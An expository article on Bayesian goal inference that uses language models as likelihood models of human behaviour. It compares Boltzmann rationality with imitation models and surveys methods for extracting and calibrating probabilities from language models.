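# Language models as likelihood models for inferring human goals and preferences

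## Bayesian goal inference and its model of human behaviour

Bayesian goal inference estimates what a person wants from what they do or say. A robot can use it to guess which tool a colleague is about to need, and a shopping site can use it to guess what a customer is looking for. It needs a model of human behaviour, because an action is evidence for a goal only if people with that goal are more likely to take it than people with some other goal. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote this model by hand, usually assuming that people are approximately rational. Some now use a language model instead.

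The calculation itself is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the behaviour. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the person had that goal. Multiplying the two for every candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the behaviour. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") stands for the rescaling. The likelihood contains the system's assumptions about how people act on their goals. It is supplied by the behaviour model, which may be a formula, a network trained on recordings of people, or a language model.

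"Goal" is used loosely in this literature. Narrowly, it means a state of the world that someone is trying to bring about, such as a finished wall. A preference is a comparison between options, such as tea over coffee. A reward function assigns a number to every course of events, so it specifies both which outcome is better and by how much. Any goal can be converted into a crude reward function, worth 1 if the person reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule works the same way for all three, but whether any of them captures what people value is a separate dispute. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a reward function may not capture the values of even one person, and learning one makes sense only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises AI researchers for largely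 adopting the premise that behaviour reveals goals without considering alternatives.

### The assumption of approximate rationality

The usual hand-written behaviour model is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option grow exponentially with the option's value:

P(option | goal) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The goal determines the value of each option, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value.

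In cognitive science, this formula underlies inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs by asking which of them would have led a planning agent to the observed actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed sixteen people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked destinations, and asked them at various points where it was heading. Their computer model gave each step a small penalty and assumed that the dot chose routes with Boltzmann probabilities, favouring those with lower total penalties. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the destination behind the gap, since it would have taken the short cut. The model reproduced that judgement and closely matched people's answers across the experiment. Because the dot had no mind, the result is evidence only about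 the observers. It supports the view that people interpret others as roughly rational, which is a weaker claim than that people are roughly rational.

Engineers use the same Boltzmann formula for reward learning, which infers a numerical function of what a person values from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all such feedback as a choice from a set of options. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the motion the robot had planned. The robot can apply the formula to these two motions and lower its estimate of how much the person values the planned one. This method requires a guess about what else the person could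 have done, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

This formula is still standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers tune chatbots to people's comparisons of their answers, and they model each comparison with the two-option version of the formula. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically use the same constant β for every annotator and comparison.

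### One cupboard, three conclusions

A small example shows how much the inference depends on the behaviour model. Someone walks into a kitchen and opens the left cupboard. Under goal A, they value the left cupboard one unit more than the right, and under goal B, one unit less. The two goals have equal prior probability.

| Behaviour model | P(left \| A) | P(left \| B) | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
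| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Habit: always goes left | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Depending on the model of behaviour, the same act is mild evidence for A, strong evidence for A, or no evidence. Watching for longer does not correct a wrong choice of model. With β = 1, each time the person opens the left cupboard, the odds on A are multiplied by about 2.7, and after five mornings the system is more than 99% sure. If the person goes left out of habit, those five mornings contain no information about the goal, and the confidence comes entirely from the formula. The behaviour alone is also not enough to determine which row of the table is right, a problem that experiments on agents with known goals expose.

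### Where hand-written models go wrong

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as independent random noise, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a commuter with three routes to work who takes the longer route A four days in a row. Given the destination and the length of each route, a Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route B for the fifth day, because its formula doesn't take earlier choices into account. They also tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. It predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested. When Laidlaw and Dragan applied the same exponential formula to whole policies (standing rules for what to do in every situation) instead of single courses of action, the predictions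 became nearly as good as those of a network trained on human play. Much of the failure therefore came from assuming that errors are independent.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison, made while developing an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without knowing the design. Training the assistant required a model of human behaviour, so the study tested eight models against the recorded actions of five human players. The players could see the design as a transparent blueprint, so the test directly measured how well each model captured the likelihood, which is the probability of a person's next action given a known goal. Models were scored by cross-entropy, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the actions people took.

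| Behaviour model | Cross-entropy, players building alone | House completed after 3, 10 and 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: learned by trial and error to maximise reward, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 79%, 99%, 100% |
| AlphaZero: trial and error plus look-ahead search | 6.85 | 82%, 100%, 100% |
| Behaviour cloning: a network trained to imitate the recordings | 1.89 | 9%, 41%, 71% |
| piKL: the imitating network plus look-ahead search | 1.98 | 26%, 75%, 91% |
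| Human players | – | 25%, 80%, 95% |

The two models that assume people pursue reward efficiently predicted poorly, and they built about three times as much as the humans did in the first three minutes. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The mixture was close to human behaviour in both individual actions and building speed. The evidence is limited to eighteen recorded sessions of one game, but the ranking of the models agrees with the Overcooked result.

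Bayes' rule compares goals with one another, so an error that lowers the likelihood of every goal by the same factor cancels out. If people dawdle whatever they are building, a model that ignores dawdling predicts their behaviour badly but may still rank their goals correctly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot be used to infer the right reward. Errors harm the inference when they favour one goal over another. In *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a much larger one is out of view. A Boltzmann model cannot represent this short-sightedness, so using one leads to the inference that the distant reward is not much better. Across the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt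 the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), fitting β to the person was useful but could not always account for a systematic bias. Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison and lower it when a language model judges that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Their β stays between 0 and 1, so lowering it can reduce the influence of a biased choice but can never make that choice count as evidence for the opposite preference.

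The Boltzmann formula still has some value. The mathematical analysis in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found it substantially more robust than the assumption that people choose perfectly, which tolerates no error in the behaviour model. Partial improvements to the behaviour model may also help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions under which a more accurate behaviour model always yields a more accurate inferred reward. It also reports that small errors in the behaviour model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward, both for simulated biases and for a bias derived from real demonstrations.

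Researchers have also written better models by hand. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces random slips with limited planning. Its simulated agent searches for a plan until a budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again, so it can walk into a dead end because it did not plan far enough ahead. On ten sequences of moves in a puzzle with doors and keys, the goals this model inferred correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight human observers, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann baseline. The method requires someone to describe the world in a formal planning language and list the possible goals in advance, and the test domains had between three and twenty goals. Imitation instead requires recordings of people in each new environment. Laidlaw and colleagues end their study by proposing that,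 for conversational assistants, the model of human behaviour could come from prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task.

### Why a language model might contain a behaviour model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, called the prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. Suppose a prompt says that tea is in the left cupboard, coffee is in the right one and Ana wants tea, then ends with "Ana opens the cupboard on the". The model assigns some probability to "left" as the next word, and another if the prompt says Ana wants coffee instead. These two probabilities can serve as P(behaviour | goal) for the two goals, without anyone having to write down values or a β. Adding a sentence about Ana's habits can change them. Getting trustworthy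 probabilities from a model takes more care than this example suggests.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of the argument that the probabilities a language model assigns to text carry information about people. People's beliefs and desires lead them to intend to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. A model that sees only the text can therefore predict it better by inferring what sort of person wrote it. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author, or of people mentioned in the text, and that these representations influence the model's predictions.

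Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of propositions, one third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without labelling who wrote each one. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set that internal state to the average for the first type, 89% of what the model generated fitted that type. However, these invented authors only list beliefs and have no goals or actions. Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment that is closer to real writing, in which a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining with 92% accuracy, although the training data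 did not include star ratings.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a current form of the idea. Marks and colleagues gave an untuned version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which connects his motive to his act. Marks and colleagues argue that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later tuning refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Goal inference depends on the model's ability to simulate the other characters, because the behaviour to be explained is the user's.

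The argument leaves open whether language models represent people as more rational than they are. The models learn from what people write about behaviour, and a story that names a character's goal usually goes on to describe actions that serve it. Habit and aimless error may appear less often in writing than in life.

Systems also differ in how much of the inference the language model performs. It can propose candidate goals for another method to weigh. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), it writes short programs that might describe an agent's behaviour, and a conventional Bayesian procedure scores each program against the agent's recorded actions. The language model can also supply the likelihood, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where a robot and a person see a construction task from different sides. For each design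 the person might have in mind, the language model generates plausible next moves and rates how well they agree with what the person did. The robot uses these ratings to update its beliefs.

A language model can also do the whole inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares several ways of dividing up the inference on one task. In the version that separates the steps most, the language model suggests preferences the agent might have, then estimates in a separate query for each one how likely the agent's action would be given that preference, and ordinary arithmetic computes the posterior. In another version the language model also computes the posterior, and in another it does every step in a single written answer. The likelihood becomes harder to find and check as more of the inference happens inside one answer.

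## Getting probabilities out of a language model

Researchers can turn a language model's next-token probabilities into a likelihood in several ways. They can add up the log-probabilities of a text that records the behaviour, read the probability of a one-token label, ask the model whether the behaviour fits the goal, count answers across repeated samples, or have the model write down a number. These methods often give different likelihoods for the same question, and the differences are sometimes large enough to change which goal looks most likely.

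### Scoring the observed words

The most direct method is to give the model a prompt that states a goal, followed by a text of what the person said or did. The model returns the log-probability of each token in that text, without generating anything, and their sum is the log-probability of the whole text. The researcher then changes the goal in the prompt, scores the same text again and subtracts one total from the other. The difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the behaviour is under one goal than under the other. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) uses the same subtraction, under the name "log Bayes factor", to compare the hypothesis that a grammar produced a sentence with the hypothesis that its words came up at random.

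Suppose Ana asks, "Is there any milk?" The total log probability of her question is −12.1 when the prompt says she wants tea and −14.4 when it says she wants black coffee. The difference is 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so her question multiplies the odds of tea over black coffee by about 10. With equal priors, the posterior for tea is 10/11, or 0.91. Both probabilities are tiny, about 6 in a million and 6 in ten million, because she could have said many other things, but only their ratio affects the posterior.

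The method works with untuned models, since the model only has to continue a text. Its weakness is that anything in the prompt that makes the words more probable counts as evidence for the goal. If the prompt describes the goal as "milky tea", the word "milk" can become more probable simply because "milky" has already appeared.

Now suppose Ana makes five remarks, each favouring tea by 10 to 1. Multiplying them gives 100,000 to 1. This is correct only if the remarks are independent once the goal is fixed, an assumption that Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, state when they write Bayes' rule as a product over pieces of evidence. Conversation breaks it all the time. If nobody answers Ana, she asks about the milk again, and the repetition says almost nothing new about what she wants to drink. The remedy is to score each remark with the earlier ones in the prompt:

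P(remark 1, remark 2 | goal) = P(remark 1 | goal) × P(remark 2 | remark 1, goal)

Once the transcript contains the first request, a repetition of it is about equally probable under both goals. If the first request favors one goal by 10 to 1 and each of four repetitions favors it by 1.1 to 1, the combined likelihood ratio is about 15 to 1. The transcript should also include the other speaker's turns, because what a person says depends on what they were asked.

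Conditioning removes only the dependence that the model can detect from the transcript. If the model assigns the wrong probabilities to what people in Ana's position say, the same error recurs at every turn. A cruder safeguard is tempering, which raises each likelihood to a power below 1, or equivalently multiplies its logarithm by that number.

| Exponent | Odds on tea from one remark | Odds on tea from five remarks |
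|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tempering) | 10 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 to 1 | 316 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Tempering the likelihoods with an exponent of 0.2 makes five equally informative remarks count as much as one. As the exponent approaches 0, every likelihood approaches 1 and the evidence stops affecting the result. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) includes such an exponent in its model of how readers interpret odd sentences, but leaves it at 1. Tempering doesn't change which goal the evidence favours, so it cannot correct a model that favours the wrong one.

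Bayes' rule does not specify the exponent, so researchers have to fit it to cases where the goal is known. A fitted value may not hold in other set-ups. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, collected models' probabilities for candidate answers to 4,975 problems before and after showing the models outside evidence. A rule with a single exponent, applied to the initial probability and the evidence together, explained about 76% of the variation on average. The exponent varied with the prompt, the way the evidence was presented and the method of extracting the probabilities.

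### One-token labels and yes-or-no questions

A researcher can avoid scoring long strings by listing the possible acts under single letters, say A for the left cupboard and B for the right, and asking the model which letter describes what Ana does next. One query per goal then gives a probability for every listed act. The usual procedure adds the probabilities of the tokens that match each letter, ignoring capitalization and spaces, and rescales the sums to total 1.

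Another option is to describe both the goal and the behaviour, ask whether they fit, and use the probability of "yes". In a game of twenty questions, Filbry and colleagues had models judge how compatible each candidate animal was with all the answers so far, then rescaled the judgements across the animals. This is convenient when nobody can list the possible observations in advance, but a rating of fit is not a likelihood. Suppose one goal is tea, which is in the left cupboard, and the other is any hot drink, with coffee in the right cupboard. Opening the left cupboard fits both goals, so a model might answer "yes" with probability 0.95 for each, which would favour neither. Yet someone who would be happy with either drink opens the left cupboard only about half the time, so the true likelihood ratio is nearly 2 to 1 in favour of tea. Ratings of fit can miss this difference because, unlike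 likelihoods, they don't have to sum to 1 across all possible acts, which is what forces a vague goal to give each fitting act a lower probability. This problem doesn't arise in twenty questions because each observation is itself a yes or a no.

The "yes" probabilities are also biased. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels each. In one set, for example, a sentence could entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label X, they asked the model separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities of "yes" should have added up to 1, but when read from the first token of the answer, their sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both questions.

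The leaning towards "no" varied by label, with an average miss of 0.477 for "entailment" and about 0.1 for "contradiction", so it would not cancel out between goals as a uniform leaning would. For the same label, the yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities differed by 0.131 on average, and still by 0.085 after rescaling the yes-or-no answers to total 1. Mixing the two formats in one calculation would therefore introduce evidence that has nothing to do with the person.

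### What cancels in Bayes' rule

Normalisation can affect the inference about goals. A factor shared by every goal cancels, but several common adjustments use a different number for each goal or change the likelihood in some other way.

A language model gives each token a score called a logit. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. Two options after the same prompt share that sum, so their logits can be compared directly. Logits can't be compared directly across goals, because different goals mean different prompts and different sums. Suppose "left" has a logit of 12 under both goals, but the logarithm of the sum is 12.5 under the first and 14.5 under the second. The probability of "left" is then 0.61 under the first goal and 0.08 under the second, a ratio of over 7 to 1. Comparing only the logits, which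 are equal, would miss this evidence about the goal.

Length corrections cause a different distortion. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. This makes sense for comparing different answers, but goal inference scores the same remark under every goal, so there is no difference in length to correct. If Ana's question has ten tokens, dividing its total log probabilities by ten turns −12.1 and −14.4 into −1.21 and −1.44, and the odds fall from 10:1 to about 1.26:1. The correction tempers the likelihood with an exponent of 0.1, and the exponent would be even smaller for a longer remark.

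When answers are restricted to a list, whether to rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 depends on which unlisted answers hold the remaining probability. Suppose the listed acts have a total probability of 0.9 under goal A, with 0.6 on "left", and 0.2 under goal B, with 0.1 on "left". Without rescaling, the likelihood ratio for "left" is 6 to 1 in favor of A. Rescaling changes the probabilities of "left" to 0.67 and 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 1.3 to 1. If people with goal B mostly go to the fridge, which isn't on the list, 6 to 1 is right and rescaling discards evidence about the goal. If the missing probability is on openings such as "Well," that don't indicate the act, rescaling is right.

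Rescaling also magnifies errors. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) proves that the error after rescaling is at most twice the original error divided by the share of probability on the allowed answers. If the original error is 0.03, the rescaled error is at most 0.075 when the allowed answers hold 80% of the probability, and at most 0.30 when they hold 20%. Li and colleagues found that the allowed answers usually held nearly all the probability, with a median share of 0.968. For questions of the form "either X or Y", however, the share fell below 0.8 nearly 30% of the time.

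### Several wordings for one act

A language model divides an act's probability among the different ways of describing it, so the probability of any single description understates that of the act. For example, "Ana opens the left cupboard", "Ana reaches into the cupboard on the left" and "Ana goes to get the tea" can all describe the same act. In a medical example from Dixon, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The more likely phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning is 0.60 both times.

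To add up the probabilities of different wordings, someone must decide which phrases mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that this is not always clear, as when "probably heads" describes a coin toss. Scoring a single wording is harmless if its share of the act's total probability is the same under every goal, because that share then cancels when the goals are compared. A prompt that mentions tea will probably break this condition by making "goes to get the tea" more probable than "opens the left cupboard". The problem mostly arises with physical acts, where a researcher or a program chose the description. When the behaviour is a remark, the person chose the words, and that choice may itself be evidence.

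### Counting samples, and what instruction tuning does to them

When token probabilities are unavailable, a system can ask the model many times what a person with a given goal would do and count the answers. If 140 of 200 answers are "left", the estimated probability is 0.7. Estimating the probability of rare behaviour takes many samples, since an act with a probability of 1% turns up about twice in 200. An act that never turns up gets a likelihood of 0, so if the person does it, the goal is permanently ruled out.

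A worse problem is that the samples may not vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and got A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. They also had it answer opinion-survey questions as particular people, described by age, sex, party and so on. For 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 calls gave the same answer.

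This is largely an effect of instruction tuning, the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo-2 through its training, measuring the distance between the distribution they asked for and the one the model produced, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance rose from 0.236 before tuning to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive stages of tuning. In a separate comparison, extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not have this effect.

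Other studies also found that models' answers were less varied after tuning. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the answer probabilities exactly instead of sampling, and found that all 15 models tested chose numbers less evenly after tuning. One model's most likely number had a probability of 0.178 before tuning, and a different number had a probability of 0.993 afterwards. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from a 14-billion-parameter model and grouped similar answers. The untuned version produced an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned version 3.58.

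Untuned models may therefore be the better source of likelihoods. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), they matched human response distributions more closely than their tuned versions did on every task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), untuned models' probabilities for moves in economic games predicted people's decisions better in all but one game setting, where the two kinds of model did nearly equally well. But untuned models follow instructions poorly. In *Spectrum Tuning*, only about half of their outputs were valid answers.

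Tempering with a single exponent probably can't undo the sharpening. Jang and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to over 16 across their test questions. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split requires dividing the logits by about 17, which would make the top two answers almost equally likely on questions with small gaps.

### Asking for a number

Jang and colleagues got far more accurate distributions by asking GPT-4o to state the percentages in one answer than by pooling answers from simulated people. On 100 survey questions, the distance from the real survey results was 0.22 for the stated percentages and 0.46 for the pooled answers. For goal inference, one could similarly ask the model how a hundred people with a given goal would divide among the possible acts.

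Any model that can write can give verbalised probabilities, which are estimates written out as text, but these tend to be coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities in writing, its 960 answers contained only eight different values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. The ratio between those two values is 19 to 1, however strong the evidence really is. A model that writes 0.05 for everything unusual also gives the same estimate for a remark with a probability of 0.001 as for one with a probability of 0.0001, although the first is ten times as probable.

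Some systems accept words such as "likely" and convert them to numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of eleven expressions. The averages were close to human norms for most expressions, but for "possible" the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models, so a conversion table made for one model may not suit another.

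### Guessing an answer and estimating its probability

Wagner and Abend object to using token probabilities as estimates of how likely events are. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model trained only to continue text reproduces how often people write "heads", which also depends on what they bother to mention. For example, untuned models associate bananas with green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model tuned to give correct answers does best by guessing "heads" on every toss, so the probability of the token "heads" should be close to 1. The correct answer is 60% only when the model is asked for the probability itself. On this view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities results from the model following the best guessing strategy.

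The objection also applies fully to asking a tuned model directly what Ana wants and reading off the probability of "tea". A model with 70% confidence in tea should still answer "tea" every time, so the probability of that answer would not match its confidence. Even if the model reported 70% accurately, that figure would be a posterior, which already includes the model's own unstated prior. If a model puts tea at 80% after seeing her act and would have put it at 60% before, the odds rose from 1.5 to 4, so the likelihood ratio for the act is only about 2.7. A system that multiplies the 80% by its own prior counts prior knowledge twice. Scoring the behaviour under each goal keeps the prior separate, so someone can inspect and change it.

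Scoring behaviour with a tuned model can have the same problem, because asking which cupboard Ana will open is also a request for a guess. If Ana prefers the left cupboard but opens it only 73% of the time, the model would probably still answer "left" nearly every time. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.99 under one goal and 0.01 under the other, seeing her open the left cupboard once favours the first goal by 99 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. In the Boltzmann formula, that is the same as raising β from 1 to 4.6. The scores would imply that people are almost perfectly rational, even if the model could correctly describe how often they are not.

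The objection is weakest when the behaviour is speech and the model has not been fine-tuned. Wagner and Abend accept that such a model's probabilities estimate how text continues, and the likelihood of a remark is one of these probabilities, provided that the training text resembles the conversation. They also concede that the probabilities current models give in words are often badly calibrated, but they argue that better training can fix this, whereas token probabilities estimate the wrong quantity.

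### Token probabilities against stated ones

Experiments in 2026 did not produce a consistent winner.

| Study | Measure | Token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average miss when a statement and its negation should total 1 (lower is better) | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Dixon | Share of market reports put in the right category (higher is better) | 0.885 | 0.815 |
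| Kim and Kang, plain question as prompt | Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one (higher is better) | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | The same | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Dixon used 200 short reports on financial markets and added up the probabilities of whole phrases, whereas Li and colleagues read only the first token of a yes-or-no answer. Those choices may partly explain why their results differ.

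Kim and Kang show that changing the prompt alone can greatly change an answer's token probability. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets, keeping every answer and its stated confidence fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability, using either the bare question or the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a confidence. The average token score rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the original prompt. On the ranking measure in the table, the gap between stated confidence and token probability moved by 0.189 on average, which is more than its average size of 0.145 with the bare question. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear reversals. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the start of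 the answer had little effect.

Changing the order of a prompt can affect a model's estimates more than changing its wording. When Dixon paraphrased prompts without changing their information, one model's estimates stayed within a preset margin 93.8% of the time and another's 100% of the time. Moving the evidence in front of the definitions lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. In goal inference, a difference in wording or order between the prompts for two goals can therefore be mistaken for evidence about the person. The prompts should be identical except for the goal, and researchers should publish them in full.

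Stated probabilities are also unreliable, especially when the model assesses something it did not write, as it does when it rates a person's behaviour. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models' confidence in the correct answer was only 0.056 higher on average, and in 46% of pairs it was the same for both answers.

### Coherence across separate questions

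A system that estimates a likelihood for each goal usually sends each question in a separate conversation, so the answers may not be consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of all the things Ana might do if she wants tea should add up to 1, but they may not if the model estimates each one separately. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about logically related future events in 30 scenarios. In separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability more than half the time in almost every test. In a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Listing the acts together under one goal is therefore a sensible precaution.

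Newer models give more consistent probabilities, even in separate conversations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven of them on problems with a hidden cause, such as a machine with one of three possible faults. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, it also estimated the probability of each cause and of the event given each cause. Potash then calculated the event's probability from these estimates. The direct and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

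Other models had larger gaps. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but when Potash reworded the question, GLM's errors mostly changed direction while Gemini's largely persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's errors. In every model, answers with larger inconsistencies also tended to be further from the truth, so a large inconsistency is a useful warning sign when the right answer is unknown. A probability can pass this check and still be wrong about a particular person. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) addresses the separate question of whether models revise their estimates as Bayes' rule requires.

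### When there are no usable log-probabilities

Many commercial services do not return token probabilities. *LLMbench* (2026), a paper on a tool for comparing models' outputs, lists them as available from OpenAI, from Google's Gemini since version 2.0, and from some hosts of open models. Other models accessed through the intermediary OpenRouter did not supply them. An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens it generates cannot be used to score a sentence that a person has already said. If an interface reports only the few most likely tokens, the behaviour in question may not be among them.

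Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "Ana wants tea, so she will go left", the word "left" is almost certain to follow, and its probability reflects only that line of reasoning. A meaningful probability would have to be averaged over many lines of reasoning, which again requires many samples. Li and colleagues and Kim and Kang switched reasoning off, so their results do not show how token probabilities behave in reasoning models.

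*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) builds a likelihood without token probabilities. The model predicts what will happen under each hypothesis, which is written in ordinary language. In classification tasks, a correct prediction gives the hypothesis a likelihood of 0.95 and a wrong one gives it 0.05. A single wrong prediction therefore lowers a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 19 relative to one that predicted correctly, but cannot eliminate it. The 0.05 is chosen by hand, and in goal inference it would be an assumption about how often people act against the prediction.

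## Scoring observed actions with a language model

Unlike a remark, an action has to be put into words before a language model can score it. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system that does this, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models). It uses a video of someone searching a simulated home, along with a written description of the scene, to judge which of two explanations better fits the person's actions. Newer systems outperform it, but its likelihood is unusually easy to find and examine.

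### From video to odds

BIP-ALM first turns the text and video into short symbolic statements. GPT-4 converts the text into facts such as In(apple, fridge) and actions such as "walk towards kitchen". A vision program extracts similar facts from the video. Jin and colleagues gave this program the simulator's outlines of the objects and the person's pose, so their test mostly excludes recognition errors. Where the video and the text conflict, the system uses the text.

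GPT-4 also converts the question into two hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a belief. The goal is an object the person wants, and the belief is a list of places where they think it might be. Beliefs matter because someone who wants an apple but wrongly thinks there are none in the fridge has no reason to open it. The list starts with every possible place, and the system removes each one when the person sees that the object isn't there.

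For each action, the language model then receives a prompt that states the goal, the state of the home and the belief, and ends with "action:". The system reads off the probability of the action the person took, which is the direct scoring method applied to a symbolic description. Finally it compares the hypotheses:

odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 = A × B × C

- A = P(latest action | goal 1, belief 1) ÷ P(latest action | goal 2, belief 2)
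- B = P(belief 1 | previous belief, state) ÷ P(belief 2 | previous belief, state)
- C = P(action | goal 1, belief at the time) ÷ P(action | goal 2, belief at the time), multiplied over all the earlier actions

The language model supplies A and C. The formula has no term for the goals' prior probabilities, so it treats them as equal.

In one of the benchmark's examples, Emily walks into the kitchen, opens and closes the sixth cabinet, and heads for the fourth. The question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows a wine glass on a kitchen table, which she passes without taking. According to the text, the only cupcake is in the microwave. If Emily wanted the wine glass, she could have taken it from the table, so a trip to a closed cabinet is improbable. If she wants a cupcake, she doesn't know where it is, so searching cabinets makes sense. Jin and colleagues give no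 probabilities for Emily, but suppose the model made each of her two walks to a cabinet twice as probable under the cupcake goal, and the opening and closing equally probable under both. Starting from even odds, the odds for the cupcake would become 4 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.80.

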